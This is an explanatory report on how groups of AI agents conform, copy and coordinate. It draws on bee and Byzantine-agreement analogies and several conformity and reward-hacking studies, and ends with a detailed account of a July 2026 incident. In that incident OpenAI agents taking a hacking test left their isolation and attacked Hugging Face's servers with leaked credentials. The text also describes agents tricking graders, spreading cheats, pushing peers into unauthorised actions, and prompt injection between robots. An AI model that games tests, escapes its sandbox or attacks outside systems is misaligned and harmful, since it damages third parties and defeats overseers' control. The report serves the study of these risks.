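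A quorum lets a group decide without counting everyone's opinion. In the researchers' computer model, a lower quorum threshold made decisions faster but less accurate. Occasionally a bee swarm takes off while scouts are still dancing strongly for different sites. It then cannot fly away and has to settle again until one site wins. Machines could use the same rule, each acting once it detects a set number of others committed to an option, but the group would run the same risk of a split.

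### Agreement when some members lie

Some groups of machines must agree on a single decision. For example, computers that jointly keep a bank's records must all accept the same transaction, even if a few of them break down or send false information. Computer scientists call a faulty member "Byzantine" if it may do anything, including sending different information to different members. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which imagines generals who surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. The loyal generals must agree on a plan even though some of the others are traitors.

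Three generals cannot guarantee agreement if one is a traitor. Suppose the first sends an order to the other two. The second receives "attack", but the third claims the order was "retreat". Either the third is lying, or the first sent two different orders. The second general sees the same messages in both cases, so cannot tell which of the other two is the traitor.

Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The three who receive the order tell one another what they heard, and each follows the majority. If one of the three lies, the true order still has a two-to-one majority. If the sender is the traitor, the other three are loyal, so they all end up with the same list of reports and make the same decision. No general has to be the permanent commander, because they can take turns sending their own opinions to the rest.

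In general, a group of n members can tolerate f faulty ones only if:

n ≥ 3f + 1

With 100 members, 3f can be at most 99, so the group can tolerate up to 33 faulty members. An infection could easily exceed that limit. In the epidemic example in the previous section, 67% of machines stayed infected in the long run, about twice the share this kind of agreement can tolerate.

The limit assumes that a member can misreport what others sent. Lamport and colleagues show that if every message carries a signature that nobody can forge, the loyal members can agree however many traitors there are. Without signatures, the members must also report on one another's reports, so the procedure would take about 10⁶⁵ messages for 100 members and 33 possible traitors. Later methods need far fewer, but exact agreement still takes more communication than the bees' rough count.

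### Leaderless networks that still have commanders

A network without a central server can still have someone in charge, as criminals' botnets show. In an ordinary botnet, infected machines get instructions from a central server, and police can cut them off by seizing it. In a peer-to-peer botnet, each infected machine keeps a list of others and exchanges updates with them directly. GameOver Zeus, which criminals used to steal banking passwords until an international police operation disrupted it in 2014, worked largely this way. Its operators could send new instructions to a few machines, which would pass them on to the rest.

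The infected machines checked those instructions for the operators' digital signature. Signatures help the loyal generals catch a traitor, but in a botnet they let the operators control a huge number of machines from a distance and prevent anyone else, including the police, from issuing commands. The peer-to-peer design made the operators harder to cut off, but they still chose the victims.

People give the Kilobots one order at the start and can then leave them alone for 12 hours. It will look as though nobody is in charge, but no robot can propose a shape, such as the letter L. Michael Rubenstein, who designed them, would like robots that come to a stretch of water and form a bridge without anyone giving them a picture of one. He called this "a whole other level of intelligence" in National Geographic's *A swarm of a thousand cooperative self organising robots*. A useful test of any supposedly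 leaderless group is to ask what it would do if people sent it nothing more, and the Kilobots would finish their letter and stop.

People can also steer a leaderless group through a few of its members. Cockroaches have no leader and prefer dark shelters, but they tend to stay where others have gathered. Scientific American's *Robotic Roaches Mess with Real Bugs' Minds* describes how researchers put small robots that smelled like cockroaches among real ones and programmed them to favour a brighter shelter. When the robots settled there, more than half of the cockroaches joined them. Scout bees are harder to fool because each one inspects a site before it recruits others. A group of AI agents would be vulnerable in the same way as the cockroaches if its members took one another's choices as evidence without checking them.

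### When the members can talk

Because language-model agents exchange text, they can also change how their group works. An agent can propose a new rule or goal and bargain with the others over it, whereas a scout bee cannot suggest a smaller quorum.

*How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms* (Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz, 2026, *Science Robotics*) mostly discusses what robot swarms could do with foundation models, and does not report a new experiment. Foundation models are AI models trained on very large amounts of data, and language models are the most widely used kind. In the article, a model can be an "operator", which reads a robot's sensor data and incoming messages and chooses what the robot does, or a "designer", which writes new control code.

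An example about a loose bolt shows how the two jobs work together. A robot photographs the bolt, and its operator model recognises the problem and tries to call a function for handling objects, which the robot lacks. The designer model writes the function, sends it to the rest of the swarm, and switches off the robot's random wandering. The operator's second call then works. With Kilobots, a person would have had to write the new program, but here one robot writes it and the others acquire it from their neighbours. A robot worm would spread along much the same path. Strobel and colleagues warn that a compromised robot might reprogram others through prompt injection.

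Such robots could also set some of their own goals. Strobel and colleagues imagine a swarm that comes across a collapsed building, decides to look for victims, and divides up the search, although nobody programmed it for that situation or ordered it to search. People would still have influenced the decision through the mission they gave the robots and the human writing in the models' training data. The robots could also set a goal that people do not want, and Strobel and colleagues mention loss of human control as the worst case.

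Negotiation is harder to manage in a large swarm. Among 1,024 robots there are 523,776 possible pairs, and each conversation adds to the text that a model must read before it acts. Strobel and colleagues suggest shortening the robots' communication range, but the swarm can then split into groups that lose contact, form different ideas of what is going on, and have trouble working together when they meet again. They also propose voting on the next action, giving every robot the same instructions, and making the models' answers less random.

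Ordinary language also copies less reliably than a computer file. AgentWorm's reworded instructions lasted only three steps on average, while a message spreading through 1,024 machines by the fastest route may have to pass through ten. To follow one detailed plan, language-model agents would probably do better to post it where all of them can read it, which is a form of stigmergy.

Formal agreement also becomes less dependable. The proof about Byzantine generals assumes that every loyal member follows the procedure exactly, but a language model may misread a step or make something up. Many agents may also fail together. If 100 agents are instances of one model, a message that misleads one could mislead most of the others, so a procedure that tolerates up to 33 faulty members would offer little protection.

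Language makes a swarm easier to supervise in one way, because people can read what the robots tell one another. That advantage could shrink if agents develop their own conventions, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Readable messages also don't help people check new code in time if a robot writes it mid-mission and uses it at once. Strobel and colleagues therefore recommend human monitoring, limits on which parts of a robot the model can change, and a list of approved commands. But a strict list would have prevented the robot in their example from dealing with the loose bolt.

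## Do AI agents copy and agree with one another without being told to?

AI agents often copy one another and settle on a common choice without being told to. Researchers have seen this happen with meaningless letters, wrong answers and ways of cheating on a test. These agents had no rule for reaching agreement, whereas scout bees follow a procedure that evolved and Byzantine generals follow one that an engineer designed. There is less evidence that agents will divide up a job and carry out a shared plan unprompted.

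### Agreeing on a meaningless choice

The simplest test comes from De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, a later version of which appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026. It works like this:

1. The researchers give half of the agents one option and half the other. The options are arbitrary letters, such as "k" and "z".
2. They pick one agent at random and show it a list of all the others, with the option each currently supports.
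3. They ask the agent which option it wants to support, and record the answer.
4. They repeat this until everyone agrees or until each agent has chosen about ten times.

The agents remember nothing from earlier rounds and get no reward for agreeing. Letters work better than words like "yes" and "no" because the models prefer "yes" almost regardless of what the other agents say. The instructions contain one social cue, calling the other agents "your friends", but rewording the instructions made little difference to the more advanced models.

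In groups of 50 agents, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

Most of the models followed the same formula. Let m be the lead of one option over the other, so that a 60/40 split gives m = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The chance that an agent picks the leading option is:

P = ½(1 + tanh βm)

The function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, which keeps P between 0 and 1. The majority force, β, measures how strongly an agent is drawn to the option most others have chosen. (The epidemic model uses the same letter for the spreading rate, which is unrelated.) An agent with β = 0 picks either option with equal probability, and one with a very high β always joins the majority.

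A lead grows if β is above 1 and shrinks if β is below 1. With the 60/40 split and a β of 2, each agent has a 69% chance of choosing the leading option, so the lead widens and the next agent is even more likely to choose it. With a β of 0.5, the chance is only 55%, so the lead shrinks until the group is back to an even split.

A majority force β above 1 produces a lasting majority, but not necessarily full agreement. With β = 2, support levels off at about 98%, because as many agents then leave the majority as join it. That leaves about one dissenter in a group of 50, who will soon join the majority by chance, but about 20 in a group of 1,000, who will almost never all join it at the same time. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that a group of N agents can agree quickly only if β is greater than roughly ½ ln N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

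Larger groups therefore need a stronger majority force, yet in most models the force weakens as the list of other agents gets longer. Each model has a size at which the two meet, and beyond it agreement becomes extremely unlikely:

| Model | Largest group likely to agree |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | more than 1,000, the largest group tested |

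Researchers put 150 Llama agents together and split them into smaller groups each time they disagreed. One group of 25 agents then agreed quickly.

The models tested were released in 2023 and 2024. The more capable ones could generally agree in larger groups, so the limits on group size may be much higher for today's models, but the experiment did not measure those limits. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that every model the team tested followed the same law, but in the preprint GPT-3.5 Turbo did not fit it. More recently, *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) asked leading models the same question many times, before and after showing them a made-up consensus, and found that their answers still shifted towards it.

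News reports have compared the limits with Dunbar's number, the roughly 150 to 250 people one person can supposedly maintain relationships with. The comparison is loose because people have to remember one another, while each of these agents only had to read a list.

### When the majority is wrong

Following the majority can make an agent give up a correct answer to a factual question, though it does no harm when the choice is between two letters. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up in which De Marzo's team asked models to compare the lengths of lines. The models were always right when alone, but began to give the wrong answer after learning that a group had chosen it. They gave way more often to "scientists" or "judges" than to "kids" or "chatbots".

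Models also adopt a wrong answer more often when it comes from peers described as AI assistants like themselves. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 openly available models the same wrong answer from seven invented peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label, 17.4% when they were labelled as AI assistants, and 11.8% when they were labelled as human. The gap between the human and unlabelled rates was too small to count as a real difference.

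Even a meaningless group label affected how often models conformed. Models assigned to "Group Blue" adopted the wrong answer 16.4% of the time when it came from other Blues and 4.2% when it came from "Group Green". An ally who gave the right answer didn't help the models much, and one from the majority's own group made no difference. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments with people in the 1950s, one such ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering cut conformity to an unlabelled majority from 13.3% to 6.7%.

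Often there is no right answer, but a model still leans one way. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, added this lean, h, to the earlier formula:

P = ½(1 + tanh β(m + h))

Suppose β is 2 and every agent leans slightly towards option A, with h = 0.1. If 45% of the group supports A, then m is −0.1, which cancels the lean. The next agent has a 50% chance of choosing A, which is higher than A's current share, so support for A tends to rise. But if only 30% support A, the chance drops to 23%, and support tends to keep falling even though every agent leans towards A.

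In groups of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, the researchers found that a large starting majority could outweigh the agents' own preference for some pairs of options but not for others. When the agents started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they settled on the first. When about 90% of them started with the second, nearly every group stayed with it. Between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the agents favoured renewables so strongly that they returned to them from any starting split. In more than 60% of about 100 such pairs, a group of Gemma agents could get stuck on the option its members disfavoured.

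Agents added temporarily can push a group into such a state. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their minds to the 50 ordinary ones, then removed them. The group did not go back to its earlier state on the gender question, but on the energy question it did, even after they had added 225. The 35 agents made up 41% of the mixed group, although the researchers call the number needed "small". At least on the gender question, someone would need a large share of the agents to shift the group, but only temporarily.

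The size of a group can also determine which option wins. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had randomly paired agents play a game in which each chooses one of two words at the same time. They gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't, and each agent remembers its last five encounters. A single agent running Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Above a certain size, which ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents depending on the model and the words, every group that agreed settled on the same word.

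Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible set of recent encounters. They then used those probabilities to simulate the large groups, rather than running a language model 10,000 times over. They use "misalignment" to mean that a group departs from its members' preferences, whether or not it conflicts with human values.

The findings on group size seem to conflict, since De Marzo's large groups fail to agree while Flint's nearly always do. The difference probably comes from the set-ups. An agent in Flint's word game gets points for matching and deals with one partner at a time, whereas an agent in De Marzo's letter experiment must read a list that grows with the group. If so, the limits of 30 or 1,000 agents apply to groups whose agents read such a list, and may not apply to a group that spreads a choice from neighbour to neighbour.

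### How cheating spreads

Agents also copy behaviour that their instructions forbid. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the automatic tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. They could submit the correct code anyway or stop and report the fault. Agents that cheated instead wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

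Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it played. About 80% of them ran a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. What these agents saw of their teammates' work made an enormous difference:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat that an audit had later reversed | 68% |
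| A cheat that an AI reviewer had read, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

The figures come from separate experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, where other agents could read it.

Vaid describes cheating as emerging "spontaneously" because 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. A later experiment traced most of this to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents working alone who read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams who did not read it. The first-round cheating came mostly from how the task was worded, and being in a team mattered only once there was something to copy.

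An agent that sees a teammate's accepted cheat learns that the method works and that the system tolerates it, and both seem to affect whether it cheats. Showing lone agents a working cheat with no author or label raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, which suggests that some hadn't known how to cheat. But agents were far more likely to copy the same code when it was labelled "accepted", and in their written reasoning they often gave that label as their justification.

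Vaid tested how far cheating would spread from one agent in networks of 256, with each agent able to see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and none of the work was labelled. On one programming problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The evidence that cheating spreads through networks therefore comes from a single problem, and Vaid does not establish why no agents cheated on the other.

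Cheating carried over to new problems only while the agent could still see its earlier work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Honest agents could limit the cheating if they warned their team early. When agents saw one unlabelled example of cheating, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the system had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

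Not every model copied the cheats. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. This result may not hold in other settings. Vaid cites Hu and colleagues, who found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

### A swarm that split over cheating

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but nobody planted one in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, a study that Google DeepMind published in September 2026. The Indian Express reports that the researchers gave 100 agents unproved mathematical statements to work on, along with a message board, a shared knowledge library and private messaging. The rules forbade tricking the program that graded the proofs.

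Within an hour, some agents had found a way to trick it. One method turned an unsolved statement into one that was trivially true. The trick spread through the shared library and private messages, and the supply of unsolved problems began to shrink.

Other agents then organised against the cheating. They checked suspicious proofs, warned their peers, staged boycotts, filed complaints and proposed changes to the grading program that would have closed the gap. The researchers had not prompted either side. Both sides used the same channels, so cutting off communication to stop the cheating would also have stopped agents from reporting it.

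Vaid, who discusses the DeepMind study, writes that the objectors reported the cheat but had no tools to stop it spreading. They may also have failed because, in Vaid's own results, the grader had already accepted the false proofs by the time the warnings arrived. Still, the 100 agents did not act as one mind. They divided into camps even though they all had the same task and could read the same messages.

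### Ninety thousand agents on one website

Laboratory groups are small and share a task. Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents may post, comment and vote, lets researchers observe a large population without a shared task. Its members run on OpenClaw, the software that AgentWorm attacked, and use many different models. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) analysed three weeks of activity from early 2026, covering 90,704 agents and 2.73 million interactions.

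Yee and Koh placed 93.5% of the agents in a low-activity group at the edge of the network, while fewer than 80 served as its main hubs. The site had no leader, but a message that reached the hubs could spread much further than one that didn't.

Yee and Koh found that phrases spread from agent to agent. An agent became more likely to use a phrase after seeing it several times, though each further exposure added less. This is weaker evidence of copying than Vaid's experiments, because Yee and Koh counted a phrase as spreading if two agents used the same two words in a row, which can easily happen by chance. They also found 10,323 cases of spreading text, but classed only 6 cases as the spread of a behaviour.

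The agents rarely cooperated. Of 60,045 technical discussions, only 164 involved at least three agents, five comments and half an hour of exchange. Only 6.7% of these group discussions met the researchers' threshold for success, and on average they scored worse than similar threads with a single agent. The comparison may be unfair to the groups, because harder problems tend to attract longer discussions. The scoring was also crude, since threads earned credit for containing code and tests whether or not these solved anything. Neither problem affects the count of group discussions, which was small for 90,000 agents.

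### Agreement is not yet cooperation

Agents agree when they make the same choice, and they cooperate when they make different choices that fit together. If 1,000 agents all pick the letter "k", they have agreed without achieving anything. Breaking into a company's network would take cooperation. Some agents would have to look for weaknesses while others wrote code or kept track of stolen passwords, and each would need to know what the others had finished.

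A strong tendency to follow the majority could even make it harder for agents to coordinate. If most agents in a team are already searching for weaknesses, a new member that follows the majority will search too, and nobody will write the code. De Marzo told Dolan that majority-following is "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself". It can give a group a shared goal or name for something, but the members still have to split up the work.

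The experiments range from simple agreement to something close to cooperation. De Marzo's agents only agreed. Vaid's agents copied a method, and each then used it for its own task. The four agents with a shared store of notes, described in the previous section, did combine their work, but the researchers had divided it up for them. DeepMind's objectors came closest to cooperation, because they checked proofs, warned others and drafted a fix, which are different jobs with one purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went further and divided up an attack.

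### Why agents copy and cooperate

Agents in a group may agree partly because they are usually instances of the same model, and so tend to respond alike to the same text. In Vaid's teams, 133 of 408 agents cheated in the first round, after each had read the same misleading sentence but before any had seen another's work.

Shared weights might also make cooperation easier. An agent looking for a teammate's note can check where it would have left one itself, and it will often be right if the teammate is a copy. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the OpenAI agents in the July incident were mostly clones. But De Marzo, Flint and Vaid mostly used groups made up of a single model, so their results cannot show how much of the agreement depended on the agents sharing a model. Soffer and colleagues came closer to isolating that effect. Their models adopted a wrong answer 16.4% of the time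 when it supposedly came from their own family of models, and 6.9% when it supposedly came from another family. An arbitrary colour had an equally large effect, so the models seem to have been responding to a label that marked the source as part of their group, whether or not the label had anything to do with their weights.

Conformity may also come from the human writing on which language models train. That writing is full of people who defer to the group, and companies then train their models further to give answers that human raters like, which encourages the models to agree. Vaid's results fit this idea, because people also break rules more readily after seeing others get away with it. But people conform much less when they have one ally, and the models did not, which fits the idea less well. The S-shaped curve is not evidence either way, since physicists use the same formula for the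 atoms in a magnet, which don't learn from human writing. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would compare models trained on different kinds of text.

Neither explanation accounts for why agents have recently become so much better at working together. Noam Brown, who leads much of OpenAI's research on groups of agents, attributes the improvement to training. According to Understanding AI, he said the company now trains its models partly alongside other agents, gives them tools to send messages, and encourages them to reach goals together. Earlier reasoning models had learned to reason without other agents. Messages from others disrupted their reasoning, and they seemed biased toward working alone.

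Nobody told the agents to cooperate on this occasion, but if Brown is right, OpenAI had already rewarded them for cooperating during training and left them to decide when to do it. Brown is well placed to know, but has given few details and also credits the models' greater general ability. OpenAI has not published a comparison of models with and without this training, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the cooperation came from the training and how much from general ability. The training also cannot explain simple conformity, which De Marzo and colleagues found in models from 2023 and 2024, when by Brown's account AI agents were still poor at cooperating.

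Agents trained to cooperate can work together on the right task, or they can jointly chase a badly designed reward. *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*, 许's Chinese summary of an interview with Brown, reports Brown's view that the fault in July lay in the models' goals and not in the use of many agents. The distinction is fair, but cooperation still makes a bad goal more dangerous, because a cheat that one agent discovers becomes available to all.

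Agents also have more reason to discuss a problem and use one another's discoveries when they are all stuck on the same problem. In Vaid's experiments, every honest solution failed the same faulty test. When agents could see that six honest teammates had failed it, 14% cheated, although none of the code they saw contained a cheat. No agents cheated when the record of teammates' attempts was empty. The Indian Express reports that DeepMind's agents also began to cheat when they reached the harder problems.

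Moltbook's agents had nothing like this. Each had its own owner, and a solution that helped one agent usually didn't help the others. They also ran on different models, most of which had probably never been trained alongside other agents, so we can't tell from the site which of these differences kept cooperation so rare.

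## What happened when OpenAI's agents found one another?

Unlike most agents on Moltbook, nearly all of OpenAI's ran the same model, and many were stuck on the same kind of problem. OpenAI had intended each one to work alone, but in less than a week in July 2026, about 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person told them to cooperate or chose the target. The agents invented rules and sometimes gave up their own chances of success to help the group, but they also broke the rules, got in one another's way and occasionally refused to take part.

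OpenAI published a detailed account on August 26, and three outside researchers published another the same day. The researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on most of what the agents posted and on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and private reasoning.

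### Stuck on an impossible test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. Some tasks are impossible, though the test's designers did not intend this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

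Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that agents were more likely to join in if OpenAI let them reason for longer. The 1,200 were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents the company had launched, some of which could run for days. Most of the 1,200 seem to have had a hopeless task and plenty of time to look for a way around it.

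About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

### A message board that agents kept reinventing

All the agents got software from the same server, where they could see traces of one another. The first known note dates from May 12, when an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach and left a message asking others to upload it. By the next day, other agents were finding notes like this and writing their own. OpenAI found that an agent often wrote the first note as a reminder to itself or to test the system, and another agent would then find it and realize that there were other agents. This is stigmergy, as in termites, but the agents could also use their notes to ask each other questions, which termites can't do with pellets.

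OpenAI missed several early signs. An internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May. On June 27, staff investigating a security alert found agents exchanging messages through the server but advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' traffic crashed the server, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages. The people leading the response did not grasp how much the agents had been communicating.

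The tests resumed on July 7. By the following afternoon, agents were leaving messages on the rebuilt server. That evening an agent unaware of those messages started a second board, which became the main one. The agent had concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked for ideas in its first post.

After the board was wiped, the agents still tended to create a new one. Other groups of agents might not have done the same, because this research model had trained while the earlier board was in use. OpenAI believes that training reinforced the model's habit of using improvised channels, which probably developed from its multi-agent training.

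### Names, mailboxes and vetoes

Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. Many more joined on July 10 and 11, when OpenAI launched new batches, so the board's growth depended partly on the company's launch schedule.

Most messages were not orders. Wijk and colleagues sorted the posts from July 7 to 13 by their wording:

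| Type of post | Number |
|---|---|
| Information or ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions or requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as plans, claims to a job, holds and vetoes | 3,810 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 |

Only about one post in twenty was mainly about coordination. This classification is rough, because a question can also give another agent something to do, but it suggests the board worked more like a busy technical forum than a chain of command.

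The agents quickly developed a common style. They named themselves, usually after their tasks, and many messages stated who was writing, who should read it and where to reply. Newcomers could learn these conventions by reading earlier posts. The agents also understood terse messages that seemed to leave out essential context. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were instances of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks.

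Personal mailboxes became one of these conventions only when other agents started using them. By the evening of July 9, the list of messages had become so long that one agent created a separate mailbox for its replies and announced it. No agent ever used it. About five hours later, a different agent created a mailbox for the same reason, apparently without having seen the first. A few minutes after that, it posted a message to a colleague on the main list because the colleague had no mailbox yet. About five hours later, the colleague began using the second agent's mailbox and then set up its own. Other agents later copied the idea, and one of their mailboxes eventually held 124 entries.

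The agents also made rules for things they shared. They used "HOLD" to ask others to leave something alone and "VETO" to block a proposal. The "owner" of a job or file was the agent responsible for it. In one team, a shared file vanished while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to replace the file because only the owner was supposed to do that. The teammate checked what the team had done in an earlier case, announced a countdown so that others could object, and restored the file when none did. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate and left it in charge.

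Another agent defeated the purpose of the same procedure by giving the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and going ahead when none replied.

The agents adopted digital signatures last. On July 13 an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted action. This was easy because any agent could write any name. That morning some agents began signing their messages so that readers could check whether two messages came from the same author. Within about two and a half hours, 19 agents had adopted the system, and they signed 429 messages by the end of the day. Signatures protect only agents that check them, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

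### A shared goal and a shared mistake

Within hours of the first message, agents had found a shortcut that gave them the flags for their tasks. They did not just submit the flags, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version did not check this, and Wijk and colleagues note that the agents could have achieved a perfect score with the flags they already had.

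The false belief gave agents with different tasks a common goal, because they would all benefit from a way to satisfy the imagined check. While pursuing that goal, they got past the isolation meant to keep them off the internet and tried to cheat the scoring system. The belief also spread easily, as when the agent that started the board included it in its notes to a successor.

Each agent could do only a limited amount of reasoning before it had to submit an answer. About ten hours after the board began, its founder had little of this allowance left. A newcomer with the same task and a much larger allowance asked the founder for its notes. The founder handed over its findings and unfinished projects, and the newcomer began giving other agents work and became one of the group's main organisers.

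One coordinator agent sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on July 9 and fell to about 5% by July 11, when other coordinators were busier. Of 30 agents the researchers picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator, in some cases through other agents that passed on part of their own job. The percentages are uncertain because they compare assignments counted in two different ways.

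One agent in a group of 1,200 gave about 10% of the assignments, so it had far more influence than an equal share would give it. But it was not a central command, since other agents gave the rest, and it was not the main organiser of the attack on Hugging Face. That role went partly to an agent called JAN183411, which started coordinating others soon after it became the first to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Neither agent had formal authority, but they had discoveries, plans or spare time that others found useful.

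Some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the others. The group wanted to run experiments that could make an agent fail its task, so the main organiser appointed recruiters to find agents that had little time left and persuade them to volunteer. One volunteer agreed to try something that might permanently crash the system it was running on. It promised to report back but never did. Over the next ten minutes, other agents expressed concern and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

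Another agent promised to take part in an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter argued that the result would "save hundreds" and urged the agent to keep its word. The agent's last recorded reasoning suggests that it took part, although the researchers could not confirm this.

One agent came up with a way for agents to send back information about the scoring after they had finished, which could help only those still working. Several others tried it, but the inventor decided that the risk to its own task was too high and called off the experiment minutes before submitting.

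Many of the volunteers thought they were sacrificing little, because they believed that seeing a flag obtained by cheating had already disqualified them. One reasoned that its own prospects were perhaps "already near zero". In fact, they could still have submitted the flag and passed.

Still, agents regularly shared discoveries that brought them no clear benefit, so self-interest doesn't explain everything they did. The researchers did not notice any agents that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing. Explicit trades, in which one agent helped another in return for a favour, were rare.

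### Why hundreds of agents joined the attack

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the search for clues about the scoring. The board's founder noticed that the company's site held records of agents taking a similar test. Access required approval, so the founder asked whether anyone had a login. On July 10 an agent called 38148C found working credentials that people had accidentally left exposed online, and shared them. Early the next morning it found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it.

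Hundreds of agents then stopped what they were doing to join the attack on Hugging Face. Before this discovery, about 20% of the agents on the board were working against the company. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90% quickly joined. They split into what they called "lanes", each working on a different part of the attack. OpenAI reports that they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private collections of code and obtained limited internal data.

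Wijk and colleagues had an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and record every motive it could find:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Access or credentials that agents could share | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
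| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

Only a quarter of these agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, so most apparently joined without being ordered to. A shared interest in the scorer was enough to lead them to the same target. Altruism was a less common reason for joining than the agents' sacrifices might suggest. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications in detail, but a few errors would not reverse a gap as large as 97 to 21.

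The agents often had no clear idea how Hugging Face could help them. Some guessed that part of the scorer might run on its servers. Many just hoped to find something interesting and report it to the group.

The agents generally knew that the attack was outside their task. Some called it unethical and took part anyway. One acknowledged that it was out of bounds, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This resembles Vaid's experiments, in which seeing a teammate cheat made other agents more likely to cheat. But nobody ran a comparison group without the message board, so it is hard to say how many of these agents would have attacked Hugging Face on their own.

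### Where the group came apart

OpenAI describes the swarm as "not a perfectly coherent intelligence", and the agents' complaints support this. The main organiser complained of "too many duplicate efforts". Another agent reported that a peer's programs kept blocking a queue it needed and that requests to pause had gone unanswered. A third had asked everyone to leave a shared file alone, then found that another agent had changed it. It could not tell whether that agent was careless or hostile.

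The group also acted on bad predictions. The agents' computing environments occasionally restarted in waves, and agents tried to predict the next wave. One agent thought the waves came at regular intervals and persuaded others to speed up their plans, but the next wave did not come when it had predicted.

Agents could also push one another into actions they had held back from. OpenAI describes one that stopped before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system because its instructions did not cover an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission and carried on, although neither agent had the authority to approve the attack.

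Some agents refused to join in. One saw others breaking into Hugging Face's servers and called it "clearly unethical". Another kept using stolen credentials but stopped short of restarting or deleting the company's machines. OpenAI also reports that a few agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

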